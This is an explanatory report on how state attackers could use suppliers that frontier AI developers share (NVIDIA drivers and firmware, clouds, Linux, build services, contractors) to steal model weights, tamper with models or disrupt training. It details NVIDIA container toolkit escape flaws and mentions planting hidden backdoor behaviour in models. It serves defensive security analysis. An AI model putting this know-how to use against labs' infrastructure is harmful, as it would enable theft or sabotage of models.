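# Shared chip, cloud and software suppliers of frontier AI developers as targets for state attackers

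## What is a shared dependency, and what could an attacker gain from one?

A shared dependency is a product, service or piece of code that several organisations need and none of them controls. Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They share many dependencies. They write much of their own training code, but to varying degrees they run it on chips, operating systems, libraries and build services from outside firms and volunteers.

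The labs most need to protect the files holding their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. RAND, a US research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that training takes huge amounts of computing power, data and know-how, while a thief with the finished weights needs little more than the model's basic design and the machines to run it.

An intelligence service that wants those weights can attack the lab directly, or it can attack a supplier whose code already runs inside the lab. States build hacking capabilities once and use them many times, as RAND noted, so each further operation costs far less than the first. This makes attacking a supplier economical, because a capability that works against a common component might work against several labs.

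An attacker has a lot of code to choose from. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a typical AI stack from 48 open-source projects. Those projects have 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the stack contains 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. It is a constructed example rather than an inventory of a real lab's software, and because it covers everything from data collection to serving users, a training cluster would need only part of it. Even so, no lab could read all of that code before running it.

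### The layers of a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of machines that work together on one model. Its software is built in layers, and the code's permissions differ widely from layer to layer.

The chip is the lowest layer. NVIDIA is the best-known supplier of graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic of training. A GPU also runs firmware, low-level software that starts and manages the chip. According to NVIDIA's driver documentation (*Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*), the firmware files for the GPU's management processor ship with the driver, so an ordinary driver update can replace them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs, describes how a separate security processor checks the signatures on this firmware before launching it. This check does not stop harmful code that was inserted before NVIDIA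 signed the firmware. An attacker could also plant a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip's design. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists model corruption, hidden backdoors and extraction of information among the possible effects.

The next layer consists of the operating system and the driver. Labs' servers generally run Linux. Thousands of contributors write it, and companies such as Canonical (the maker of Ubuntu) package it. Its core, the kernel, controls memory, files, devices and every running program. One part of NVIDIA's driver runs inside the kernel, and another, which belongs to the CUDA software layer, runs inside the user's program. The kernel and the driver's kernel part are privileged code, meaning software that can read or change almost everything on a machine. Errors in this code are common. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性*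 (2026), a Japanese trade report, counted 98 vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's display driver in a single bulletin of 30 September 2026, 63 of them of high severity. According to an entry in the vulnerability database GCVE, one flaw in the driver's kernel layer might let a user read or tamper with data, run code, gain privileges or crash the system.

The container sits above the driver. It is a packaged program that runs separately from others but shares the machine's kernel. Engineers often start from a ready-made image, such as one from NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, and add their own code. A container's contents should be able to access only what the operator has granted them, but a flaw in the kernel can break that boundary. According to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026), someone released working attack code in September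 2026 for a Linux kernel flaw that could let a program escape its container and take over the host as administrator, and Ubuntu 26.04 had no fix yet.

The framework, the library researchers use to define and train a model, runs inside the container. The main ones are PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Google's JAX. They work with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for passing data between GPUs. A framework has no special privileges on the machine, but an attacker who compromised one would hardly need any to steal a model, because the framework runs with the training job's permissions and manages the memory that holds the weights.

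The orchestrator, usually Kubernetes or Slurm (both open source), assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster and starts them. It can start programs across the cluster, so an attacker who controls it can generally run code on any machine it manages, and can often obtain the passwords and keys that jobs receive at start-up.

A lab that rents its machines also depends on its cloud account, the login and permissions through which staff create machines, attach storage and grant access. The provider has access beneath that account because it owns the hardware and, on virtual machines, runs the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer among several customers. In November 2026, researchers read 127 GB of a host's memory from a virtual machine rented from DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). They used a flaw in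 KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that affected machines with AMD processors and a feature called nested virtualization. A lab that rents whole physical machines doesn't share them with other customers, so those customers can't read its memory this way, but the provider still has access.

The last shared dependency is the build service, also called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), which automatically builds, tests and publishes software whenever its code changes. These services need credentials, and Cesarano and Monperrus list those for package registries, model registries, container registries and production clusters. They also note that one CI/CD system may build the containers, publish the packages, export the saved models and deploy the settings. A build service can therefore affect what runs on every GPU, even if it never uses one itself. An intruder there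 can add harmful code to a product that still carries a valid signature, because the legitimate build system produced it.

### Three routes through a supplier

An attacker can get from a supplier to its customers in three ways.

- A malicious release is a version of genuine software into which an attacker has put harmful code before customers install it. In May 2026 a poisoned version of TanStack, a common open-source library, infected two employee devices at OpenAI.
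- A shared flaw is an unintended vulnerability in code that many organisations run. The KVM error is one.
- A supplier breach is a break-in at a supplier that exposes customers' secrets or lets the intruder act through the supplier's service. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a framework for protecting software builds, gives a made-up but realistic case: a build company lets its on-call engineers log in to build machines, and an intruder uses that access to change a customer's build while it runs.

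Each route requires something different of the attacker. A malicious release, for example, has no effect until somebody installs it. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that two devices were infected while the company was rolling out a control that refuses very new package versions. Those devices had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the download. The attacker took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI, which had hired an outside forensics firm, found no evidence of harm to its production systems or intellectual property. The malicious release reached the lab's office computers, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it reached a training cluster.

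An attacker using a shared flaw does not need the victim to install anything new, because the victim already runs the flawed code, but the attacker still has to reach that code. Exploiting the KVM flaw required a virtual machine on the same host, and exploiting the Ubuntu flaw required code already running inside a container. Attackers therefore often need some other foothold before they can exploit a flaw in privileged code.

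If a supplier holds a customer's cloud key, an intruder who breaches the supplier can use the key to log in. If the supplier operates the customer's machines, the intruder may be able to act as the operator. These attacks may not require an update or access to vulnerable code.

This matters for defence because the remedies conflict. Waiting a few weeks before installing an update gives others time to discover a malicious release, but it also leaves any known flaw the update fixes open for those weeks. Neither waiting nor updating promptly helps much when the intruder is using the supplier's own access.

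Real attacks also combine these routes. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that many AI developers use to connect to models. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the company published a key by mistake in May 2026, then removed the file but forgot to cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to enter LiteLLM's systems and take control of all its code repositories (a supplier breach), then published a version that stole passwords and keys (a malicious release). That version was online for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz. Roughly four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they opened. The download count overstates the number of victims, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly.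 The speed matters more, because a customer that noticed the next morning was too late to stop the first login attempts.

### What a state might want

A state attacking a lab could aim to steal the weights, alter models or research, or stop the work. These aims threaten, in order, confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional goals of computer security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending labs against the most capable states, is meant to protect all three. RAND's 2024 analysis covers only the theft of weights, so its ratings can't be assumed to apply to sabotage.

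Stealing a model requires permission to read its weights and a way to get them out, which is often the harder part. Frontier models take up terabytes, so copying them out is slow and easier to notice. Thiergart and colleagues also propose physically limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A compromised framework could therefore read a whole model and still be unable to send it out. Research ideas are much smaller, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a short conversation or written description can convey a valuable one. An attacker who wants the methods more than the model may need access only to an engineer's laptop or a code repository.

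Altering a model requires write access to the training data, the code, a compiled library or the weights themselves, but it does not require moving terabytes of data out unnoticed. It can also be very hard to detect afterwards. With ordinary software, an independent party can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files. A difference points to tampering. This check does not work for training, because computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. Over millions of steps these differences grow, and two untampered runs of the same procedure end in different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore conclude that a mismatch proves nothing, and that an attacker inside the training environment could produce a tampered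 model with valid paperwork. A precise change, such as a hidden behaviour that survives later training, presumably takes a good deal of knowledge about the lab's methods, though less would be needed just to make a training run turn out somewhat worse.

Stopping a lab's work can require the least access of all. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reported a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that monitors GPUs. The tool was exposed to attack on hundreds of GPU servers, and an attacker could crash it without a password. This is a modest example, because losing the monitoring is not the same as losing the training run. An attacker can also interrupt work without entering the lab, for instance by making a registry stop serving a package that builds require. SLSA lists this threat but leaves it outside version 1.0 of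 its framework. Labs can recover from a short interruption fairly easily because they save their progress during training. To keep a lab idle for months, an attacker would need lasting control of something the lab cannot replace.

An attacker's aim also changes what a lab must build. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the construction rules for a secure facility depend on whether the lab is concerned only about theft of model weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage and theft of research.

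### How capable an attacker?

State attackers vary widely, and they are usually described more precisely using RAND's 2024 work, which sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each capacity has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Category | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
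| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

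The top two categories matter most for state attackers. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful to which they give the highest priority. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but the wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that someone could plausibly make the same claim about OC5 operations. SL5 is still a goal for the industry, and the group behind the draft standard wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

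The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through the software supply chain as highly feasible for all five categories of attacker, even the weakest (OC1), because so much AI work depends on open-source code that anyone can try to poison. They thought tampering with hardware would be much harder for OC1 and OC2, which lack the necessary physical access or contacts in manufacturing. These ratings are judgements about the theft of research ideas, not counts of incidents. When RAND's earlier panel considered the theft of weights, its members gave widely varying answers about supply-chain attacks. Across all types of attack, they agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Many of the panel's national security experts said that the great majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

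## Which suppliers do the frontier developers actually share?

An attacker can use one compromised supplier against several labs only if those labs all run its product somewhere useful to the attacker. Most labs depend on NVIDIA, but Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses chips from three companies. The labs also rent from the same clouds and download the same free software, mostly regardless of which chips they use.

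The table compares five labs across five layers, with the Chinese developer DeepSeek included for contrast. Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job as NVIDIA's GPUs. A year in brackets shows when the company made the statement an entry is based on. A dash means that the table gives no answer, not that the company keeps it secret.

| Developer | Accelerator | Cloud or site | Framework | Orchestrator | Hosting of private code |
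|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NVIDIA; contracts with AMD and Broadcom | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | PyTorch (2020) | Kubernetes (2021) | — |
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPU, NVIDIA; AMD on order | Amazon (primary), Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Lambda and others | — | — | — |
| Google DeepMind | TPU | Google's own | JAX (2023) | Pathways, in-house (2023) | In-house (2016) |
| Meta | NVIDIA; some chips of its own | Its own; also Google Cloud | PyTorch (2024) | MAST, in-house (2024) | In-house (2022) |
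| xAI | NVIDIA | Colossus sites of its parent, SpaceX | JAX (2023) | Kubernetes (2023) | — |
| DeepSeek | NVIDIA (2024); Huawei Ascend for serving users | Its own (2024) | HAI-LLM, in-house (2024) | HAI Platform, in-house (2024) | — |

The entries in the three right-hand columns are based on old statements. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch, and in 2021 it described a Kubernetes cluster of 7,500 machines. xAI named JAX and Kubernetes when it introduced its first Grok model in 2023. Most of the other framework and orchestrator entries come from technical reports on Google's first Gemini models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. A lab can replace its scheduler without announcing it, so these entries are better treated as leads than as a description of what labs use in late 2026.

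Even so, they suggest that the labs don't all run the same software stack. Two of the labs chose PyTorch and two chose JAX, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek each wrote their own orchestrator. Slurm, whose developer NVIDIA bought in December 2025, is not in the table, but some labs may use it for frontier training without having said so.

### Does every lab depend on NVIDIA?

A lab can "depend" on NVIDIA in three senses. It may have some NVIDIA chips, perhaps for small experiments. It may keep model weights on them, as it must on any machine that trains a model or serves it to customers. Or it may have so few alternatives that its work would stop without NVIDIA. The second sense matters for theft, since a thief needs only one poorly protected copy of the weights. The third matters if an attacker wants to shut a lab down for months, which is harder if the lab can move its work to other chips.

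Google is the clearest exception to the claim. It trained earlier Gemini models on TPUs, according to its technical reports, and it runs those TPUs in its own data centres. Machines without NVIDIA chips do not need NVIDIA's driver, so a flaw in that driver would not expose them. However, Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer Gemini on NVIDIA's Blackwell systems to customers who want to run it on their own premises, so some Gemini weights are probably on NVIDIA hardware.

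Anthropic has spread its work more widely than any other lab in the table. In October 2025 it described a strategy of using "three chip platforms", and in April 2026 it confirmed that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Amazon is its primary cloud provider and training partner. Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS's Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* describes an Amazon cluster with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips on which Anthropic began training Claude. In an April 2026 announcement published by Anthropic, Amazon's chief executive said Anthropic had committed to running its models on Trainium for the next decade.

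Claude's weights have therefore been on three kinds of chip. Anthropic could presumably keep working if NVIDIA's supply failed, though with much less capacity. But its weights are not out of reach of NVIDIA's software, because it also runs Claude on large numbers of NVIDIA GPUs. SpaceX supplies it with 325,000 NVIDIA chips, according to The Next Web. In September 2026 it added a six-year, $35 billion contract with Lambda, a cloud start-up that NVIDIA backs (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*). AMD is set to become a fourth chip supplier, as SiliconANGLE reported in July in *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

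Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of the proportions. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the minimum sums that Anthropic has promised to three cloud companies from an amended version of its 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. Google is due about $121 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. About 84 percent of it goes to Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips, but some of that may pay for NVIDIA GPUs, which both also rent out. Microsoft's share probably pays for NVIDIA GPUs, the only chips Converge Digest lists for Anthropic's work on Microsoft's cloud.

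The larger totals in the press are less useful because they evidently count different commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a much lower figure than the $800 billion headline figure in Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Downing's more relevant figure is the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. Labs train and test unreleased models on research machines, so anyone who looks only at where customers' requests run will miss some of the most valuable weights.

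OpenAI has also signed contracts with several chipmakers. In October 2025 it agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs and to develop its own chip with Broadcom. The first deliveries of both are planned for the second half of 2026. It has also spread its cloud contracts, committing to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft and signing a $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025. OpenAI's published plans suggest that it will depend less on NVIDIA once the AMD and Broadcom hardware is running in quantity, but signing the contracts does not move any model weights onto that hardware.

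Meta and xAI are the clearest examples of frontier developers that rely on NVIDIA chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and it has mostly used its own chips for other work, such as ranking posts and advertisements. xAI built its first Colossus system from 100,000 H100s. Neither company has described training a frontier model on non-NVIDIA chips.

DeepSeek has moved some of its work from NVIDIA chips to Huawei chips. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s, chips that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. TechNode reported that by December 2026 DeepSeek was handling substantial user traffic for its newer V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. That puts the weights of a current model on Chinese hardware, but the report concerned serving, which is easier to move to different chips than training is.

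All six developers have a link to NVIDIA, and all but Google are known to have trained important models on its chips. However, Google can train a frontier model without NVIDIA, and Anthropic probably can too.

### The labs as each other's customers

The table shows more overlap among cloud suppliers than among chip suppliers. Google operates machines for three labs it competes with. It supplies Anthropic and has a $10 billion cloud contract with Meta, and OpenAI serves models through its cloud. Microsoft and Amazon each supply both OpenAI and Anthropic.

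xAI's parent company is in a similar position. SpaceX's own stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quoted in May, states that xAI was training Grok 5 at the Colossus II site. The same filing discloses that Anthropic rents capacity at both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Two competing labs thus have machines at one site under one operator. The filing does not say whether they share any network, storage or management system there, and the answer would matter a great deal to an attacker.

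Contract terms also affect how dependent a developer is on a supplier. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), whereas Anthropic must pay its minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's headline, so it may rely less on other companies' data centres over time, but it will still need other companies' chips. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, put Anthropic's leases connected with Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs, at $161.2 billion.

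This section relies on public records, which have large gaps. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. The documents described 18 relationships, but Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four: those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Anthropic named NVIDIA, but NVIDIA's filings for the year did not name Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus did not mention Akamai, despite a commitment of about $11.6 billion to that company. Since a company about to sell shares can leave out a supplier this large, a supplier's absence from the table above is weak evidence that a lab doesn't use it.

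### What the two measurement studies count

Two research groups have tried to measure shared suppliers more systematically, one by counting business relationships and the other by counting code.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, began with 36 companies and institutes that develop large models. They searched Google for each one alongside words such as "partnership", "agreement", "investment" and "licensing", month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. The searches returned more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model then extracted every relationship the documents described, such as one company supplying chips to another. The researchers tried to verify 50 of these relationships by hand. They found that 45 were entirely correct and one had the wrong status (proposed instead of established),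 and they could not verify the other four.

They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists normally use for market shares. The index is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first company's share of all the relationships counted, s₂ is the second company's, and so on. Squaring gives large shares more weight. With four companies holding a quarter each, the index is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. If one of the four holds 70 percent and the others hold 10 percent each, it rises to 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large companies that would produce the same index, which is four in the first case and about two in the second.

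| Relationships counted | Companies | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 |
| AI computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 |
| AI data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 |

Computing and hardware is the most concentrated of these groups. It contains 740 companies, but its relationships are as concentrated as if about 18 companies held equal shares of them. Cen and colleagues sorted companies into clusters whose members deal mostly with one another, then counted each company's links to other clusters. In computing and hardware, NVIDIA had 165 such links, AMD had 48, and Microsoft and Google had 46 each.

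The 0.054 figure is based on counts of reported relationships, not on chips or dollars, so it doesn't measure technical dependence or market power. The study counts a relationship once for each month in which documents report it, whatever its size, so the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, which appears in 47 months, counts 47 times. A small supplier that gets a lot of press can therefore outweigh a large one that gets none. US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 0.18, and AI hardware would look quite competitive by that standard, but Cen and colleagues expect that shares based on revenue would show more concentration.

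The bias is worse for software, because the searches were for deals, and companies can download free software such as the Linux kernel without one. A free component that every lab runs with administrator privileges on every machine could be almost absent from this dataset, while a chatbot partnership is prominent. The study is good evidence about which companies do business together, and a security team could use it to find suppliers to ask about, but it doesn't show what a supplier's code can access.

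The trend over time is also hard to interpret. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration rose between late 2022 and mid-2026, and the share of relationships held by the top tenth of companies did rise overall. But they also report a rise in the equivalent number of equal companies, which by itself would mean less concentration.

Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, which draws in 11,508 packages. They listed the jobs that an AI system needs done, such as scheduling training or storing models, and asked a language model to suggest projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production, and every job has at least one project that met this test.

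The stack does show that most of the code arrives without anyone choosing it. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines, and the packages they pull in add another 309 million, nearly four times as many. More than half of the directly chosen code, 51 million lines, is general infrastructure, such as tools for containers, builds and monitoring. AI companies are most likely to share this code with everyone else.

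The count leaves out some of the most privileged code because Cesarano and Monperrus followed the dependencies that package managers record, and package managers do not record that a container needs the host's Linux kernel or an NVIDIA driver. They also did not follow indirect dependencies for C and C++ projects. The total is therefore too low even for the stack it describes. Measuring how much two labs share would require both labs' inventories, with exact versions, and neither study had an inventory from any lab.

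### What stays common when the chips differ

Linux is the clearest example, because it runs on servers with TPUs, Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Google and Amazon maintain their own versions, and other labs buy support from companies such as Canonical. A flaw in kernel code that all these versions share could still affect every developer in the table, even in clusters without NVIDIA hardware.

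All six developers publish some code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Google and Meta keep private code on their own systems, which a break-in at GitHub would not directly expose. The break-in might still reach them indirectly, because PyTorch, JAX and Kubernetes are developed on GitHub, and an intruder's change there could end up in a release that a lab later installs.

Different chip designs are also often made in the same factories. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. TSMC came first when Cen and colleagues ranked companies by how far up the supply chain they are. Broadcom, also near the top, helps develop Google's TPUs and is developing OpenAI's chip. A lab that buys from three chip companies may therefore still depend on one manufacturer. It is less certain how much an attacker could do by targeting that manufacturer. A factory does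 not send out code updates, and usefully altering a finished design would take rare skills and months of lead time. Interrupting supply is easier to imagine, but it would affect future clusters far more than those already running.

Contractors are easy to overlook because their products never run in the cluster. Some evaluate models before release. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes reports that one such company had worked for all three labs. Others prepare training data. Scale AI, which pays people to write and label examples, had supplied OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta by June 2025, according to documents that Cen and colleagues collected. Meta then bought 49 percent of the company, and some of Meta's competitors may since have taken their work elsewhere. A data contractor could be more useful to attackers for altering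 a model than for stealing one, because the lab trains on the contractor's files but usually gives it no access to the model's weights.

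## What could faulty or malicious NVIDIA software do inside a GPU cluster?

NVIDIA's driver can read and alter almost everything a training job keeps on a machine, so a malicious version could copy or corrupt the model. However, the flaws that outside researchers have explained in most detail are in a different NVIDIA product, a small tool that connects containers to GPUs. Those flaws are most dangerous where strangers share machines, and less dangerous on a cluster that runs only a lab's own programs.

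### From a Python call to GPU memory

Suppose a researcher's Python program asks PyTorch to multiply two large tables of numbers, one of which holds some of the model's weights. PyTorch usually passes the multiplication to one of NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, such as cuBLAS, along with the addresses of both tables in the GPU's memory. PyTorch and cuBLAS both run inside the researcher's program and have no special rights over the machine, but they can read every weight the program holds on that GPU, as can NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs.

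The library then calls the user-space driver, the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside ordinary programs. This code turns the request into GPU commands and queues them. It has the same permissions as the program it runs in. PyTorch and cuBLAS are files in the container image, but the user-space driver usually comes from the host, and NVIDIA's container toolkit attaches it when the container starts. Updating the host's driver therefore changes the NVIDIA code that runs inside the container, even if the lab has frozen every file in the image.

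The kernel driver, the privileged part of the software, assigns GPU memory to programs and sets up the tables that stop one program from reading another's data. After that, a program can send most of its work straight to the GPU, so the kernel driver doesn't handle each multiplication. But a malicious kernel driver could change the tables and read the host's main memory, including passwords and keys that other programs hold there.

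On recent data-centre GPUs, firmware running on a management processor on the GPU, called the GSP, does much of the work that the kernel driver used to do. Malicious GSP firmware could presumably read the GPU memory it manages, and security tools on the host could not easily detect this because they cannot inspect that processor. Confidential computing, a set of hardware protections against the machine's operator, still requires trust in NVIDIA because NVIDIA's firmware helps enforce it.

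| Component | Where it runs | Privileged? | Can it read weights? | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | In the job's program | No | Yes, the job's own | Open |
| cuBLAS, cuDNN (arithmetic) | In the job's program | No | Yes, the job's own | Closed |
| NCCL (communication) | In the job's program | No | Yes, the job's own | Open |
| User-space driver | In the job's program, but supplied by the host | No | Yes, the job's own | Closed |
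| Kernel driver | In the host's kernel | Yes | Yes, those of every job on the machine | Open version available |
| GSP firmware | On the GPU | Yes, over the GPU | Probably, those on that GPU | Closed |
| Container toolkit | On the host, while a container starts | Yes | Yes, through its control of the host | Open |

NVIDIA published the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022, and its newest data-centre GPUs work only with this open version. Outsiders can therefore inspect the part of the software with the most power over the host, but not the user-space driver or the firmware, which now does much of the kernel driver's former work.

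Labs generally split a frontier model's weights across many GPUs, so malicious code on a single machine would get only a fragment. But a driver update usually goes to every machine in a cluster. Training jobs also regularly save their progress in files called checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of how well existing security standards fit training sites, points out that a checkpoint is both a means of recovery and a portable copy of the model. An attacker who used a malicious driver to steal the keys to checkpoint storage would not need to collect the fragments from each GPU.

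### NVIDIA's management tools and container images

NVIDIA also supplies software that installs and supervises these components. Its GPU Operator, an open-source add-on for Kubernetes, puts the container toolkit on each GPU machine and can also install the driver. An attacker who controlled the Operator could replace privileged software throughout a cluster. Base Command Manager, a commercial product whose code is mostly closed, can even install the machines' operating system. The monitoring tool DCGM, whose exporter had the crash flaw that Markovic reported, is less powerful, but many operators run it on every GPU server.

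An attacker could also use the container images in NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, which bundle a framework with NVIDIA's libraries, some of them closed-source. A malicious image would start with only the job's permissions, which would be enough to read the job's weights. It would need another flaw or careless settings to take over the host.

The Foundation for American Innovation is particularly concerned about the management plane, the systems staff use to control a data centre. These include the orchestrator, the tools that update firmware, the software that manages the network between GPUs, and the small controllers on server boards that let staff restart or reinstall a machine remotely. A compromise of these systems can spread through a whole cluster. The foundation recommends giving them the highest level of protection, isolating their networks and vetting the companies that provide firmware.

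Vetting may be difficult. Network cards, switches and data-processing units (network cards with their own processors) also run firmware, and NVIDIA makes all three as well as GPUs. The same review notes that having few suppliers weakens a buyer's bargaining position. If NVIDIA refused to let a lab inspect its firmware, the lab would have few other places to buy comparable equipment.

### Why the container toolkit needs high privilege

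A container normally can't use a machine's GPUs, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives it access. Wiz, a cloud security company, describes how this works with Docker, a common program for running containers. When a user starts a container, the toolkit adds a set-up step to the container's definition. A program called runc starts building the container, then runs this step, which attaches the GPU devices and NVIDIA's libraries. runc then applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the user's program.

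The set-up step has to run on the host with high privileges, because a container that could attach the host's devices to itself would not be properly isolated. This is dangerous because the step runs after the container image's files are in place but before important restrictions take effect. Whoever built the image chose those files, so a privileged program is handling files that an attacker may have prepared.

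Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in how the toolkit handles this material. The three best-documented ones are below, with their numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and their severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Severity | Type of error | Fixed in toolkit version | Wiz's estimate of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | A file location could change between the check and the use | 1.16.2, incompletely | Over 35% of cloud environments |
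| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | The same error, reachable despite the first fix | 1.17.4 | None published separately |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | A privileged program accepted settings from the image | 1.17.8 | 37% of cloud environments |

All three essentially require the attacker to get a machine with a vulnerable toolkit to run a container image that the attacker controls. The machine does not have to be reachable from the internet.

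### The 2024 flaw and its incomplete fix

Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132 to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), an advisory for the EU's institutions, classifies it as a time-of-check/time-of-use error. The toolkit looked up the location of certain library files in the image and used that location a moment later. In between, a malicious image could change what was there, so that the toolkit attached the host's files instead. The container could then read the host's whole file system, and Wiz showed how an attacker could use this access to take control of the machine.

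NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 on 26 September, 25 days after the flaw was reported. Amazon had to update its managed Kubernetes service and its Bottlerocket operating system, according to Wiz (2024). Wiz also found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and that in some cases an attacker could have taken over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. In a conference talk, two Wiz researchers described a container escape at the cloud company DigitalOcean (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025).

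The first fix blocked one way of redirecting the toolkit to the host's files, but an attacker could still do so using storage shared between containers and careful timing. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes finding this gap while reviewing the patch. *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025), a notice sent from a Huawei address to a public security mailing list, credits Lei Wang of Huawei with the discovery. Wiz's account credits NVIDIA's security team with recognising that the patch was insufficient.

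Customers who had updated in September 2024 therefore remained vulnerable until they installed version 1.17.4, which Yupeng was recommending by mid-February 2025. According to Trend Micro, even that version is vulnerable if an administrator turns on an optional compatibility feature. Several groups evidently found the same gap by studying a published patch. A well-funded intelligence service could do the same and would have no reason to report the gap to NVIDIA.

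Extra isolation software did not always help. Google's gVisor, which Ben Sasson and Riancho recommend, adds a barrier between a container and the host's kernel. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could still expose the host's files to a container running under gVisor, although the final step to controlling the machine needed adjustment on some Linux versions. The mistake happened outside the barrier because the toolkit was acting on the host while preparing the container.

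### The 2025 flaw

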